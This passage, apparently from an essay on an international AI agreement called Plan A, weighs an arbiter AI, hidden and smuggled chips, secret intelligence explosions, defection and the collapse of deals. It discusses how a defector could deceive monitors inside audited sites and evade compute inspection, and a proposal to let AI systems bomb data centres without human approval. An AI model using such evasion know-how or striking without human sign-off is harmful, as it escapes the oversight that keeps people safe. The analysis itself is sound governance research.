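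The opposite remedy is to transfer power permanently before the lead becomes decisive. At the level of danger in the running example, a leader promised 75 per cent should be willing to complete the transfer while its chance of winning is below 84 per cent. But an arbiter built that early would soon face AI systems more capable than itself. The parties would have to keep upgrading it, and each upgrade would be a chance to tamper with it. A leader that thought these risks raised the arbiter's chance of failure to 15 per cent would no longer sign.

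### How much computing power could a cheat hide?

Once the arbiter can enforce the agreement, a leader that wants dominance has to pursue it in secret. The planners expect inspectors to trace 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, and think a country hiding the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach dominance. According to Astral Codex Ten, most chips are in data centres the size of small cities that need whole power plants, and inspectors could trace most of the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia, which designs the chips, and TSMC, which makes them.

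Smuggling shows how chips can go unrecorded. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and news reports account for nearly 300,000, so on the median estimate more than half of the smuggled computing power is missing from public records.

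These figures suggest what a bad case would look like. Davidson puts China's share of the world's computing power before the deal at 8 per cent. If a third of that were smuggled and stayed hidden, inspectors would miss about 2.7 per cent of the world's chips instead of 1.5. The planners could still be right, because smuggled chips may sit in large buildings that inspectors would find.

The planners estimate that ten times as much computing power makes the final burst of AI self-improvement about five times as fast. If the same rule held for a whole secret project, the extra chips would shorten it from ten years to under seven. Better algorithms and chips would shorten it further, since a system that needs an enormous data centre today may eventually need only a university's computers. Plan A's handover comes roughly a decade after the deal, which leaves little margin for these speedups.

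*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* says it is plausible that AI companies would want to hide a breakthrough that took only a few months to produce extremely powerful systems. It also lists common objections to the idea that they could keep it secret, including that a large workforce would leak, foreign spies would probably notice, and the project would use conspicuous amounts of energy. These objections are strong for a project that lasts ten years but much weaker for one that lasts a few weeks.

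### The chips everyone can see

Davidson is more worried about the declared data centres than about hidden chips. Plan A restrains software progress while the world keeps building chips, so computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the planners' rule, a burst of self-improvement that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A defector could also immediately use every published algorithm that the regulators had banned. If it could deceive the monitors for a short time, its safest option would therefore be to cheat inside the audited sites, where a search for hidden chips would not detect it.

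Plan A relies on each side's ability to destroy the other's data centres. Davidson doubts that the victim of a defection would notice quickly enough, since a delay of days could be fatal, or that it could destroy the sites before the defector sent troops to defend them. He worries most that the victim would choose not to attack. A country that destroyed its cheating rival's data centres would lose its own, so fear of retaliation would discourage punishment just as it discourages a nuclear attack. The victim would also have to destroy the rival's chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

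Evidence of cheating would also often be unclear. Radar can detect missiles, but a critic of the AI Futures Project points out that the sign of a dangerous AI project might be a panel of experts who disagree.

Davidson's tentative remedy is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would make punishment more certain and is close to what an arbiter AI is for, but a false alarm would do far more harm.

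He also proposes pausing chip production first and letting software improve slowly, to keep a dangerous stock of chips from building up. But software leaks more easily than hardware, so this would help secret projects, which is partly why the planners limited software. The obvious measures against the danger from declared chips increase the danger from hidden ones, and vice versa.

### Bad faith and successors

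A party may sign without intending to accept the arbiter. A follower could use the agreement to slow the leader, copy its methods and leave once it had caught up. In the running example, the follower expects 0.225 from an honest deal with a 25 per cent share, but 0.40 from restarting the race at even odds. The leader would also expect 0.40 from that race, so it should refuse to sign if it thinks the chance that the follower is planning this is above about 13 per cent. A leader can also deceive a follower by hiding its best systems while the follower stops work.

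The usual protection against defection is to make both sides give up something valuable early. A party that planned to leave would lose its new data centres, and an honest one would have less to fear from signing. But a dishonest follower mainly wants knowledge, which the agreement can't take back once it is shared. The parties could wait until late in the process to share research, but the follower would then get little for its early concessions, much as the Soviet Union would have under the Baruch Plan.

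Even if both signatories are sincere, their successors may not be. Astral Codex Ten cites the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. The planners put the chance that Plan A collapses or is seriously impaired within a decade at 48 per cent, or about 6 per cent a year. At that rate, a three-year wait for the arbiter would carry an 18 per cent chance of collapse or serious impairment. A shorter wait would expose the deal to fewer elections and changes of leadership, but leave less time to find out whether the arbiter was trustworthy.

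Prosperity could discourage a leader's successors from openly leaving the agreement. Plan A pays every American a dividend from AI, which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, and a president who broke the deal would put those payments at risk. But voters would be just as reluctant to lose them to punish a Chinese violation, so the larger the payments, the more safely China could cheat.
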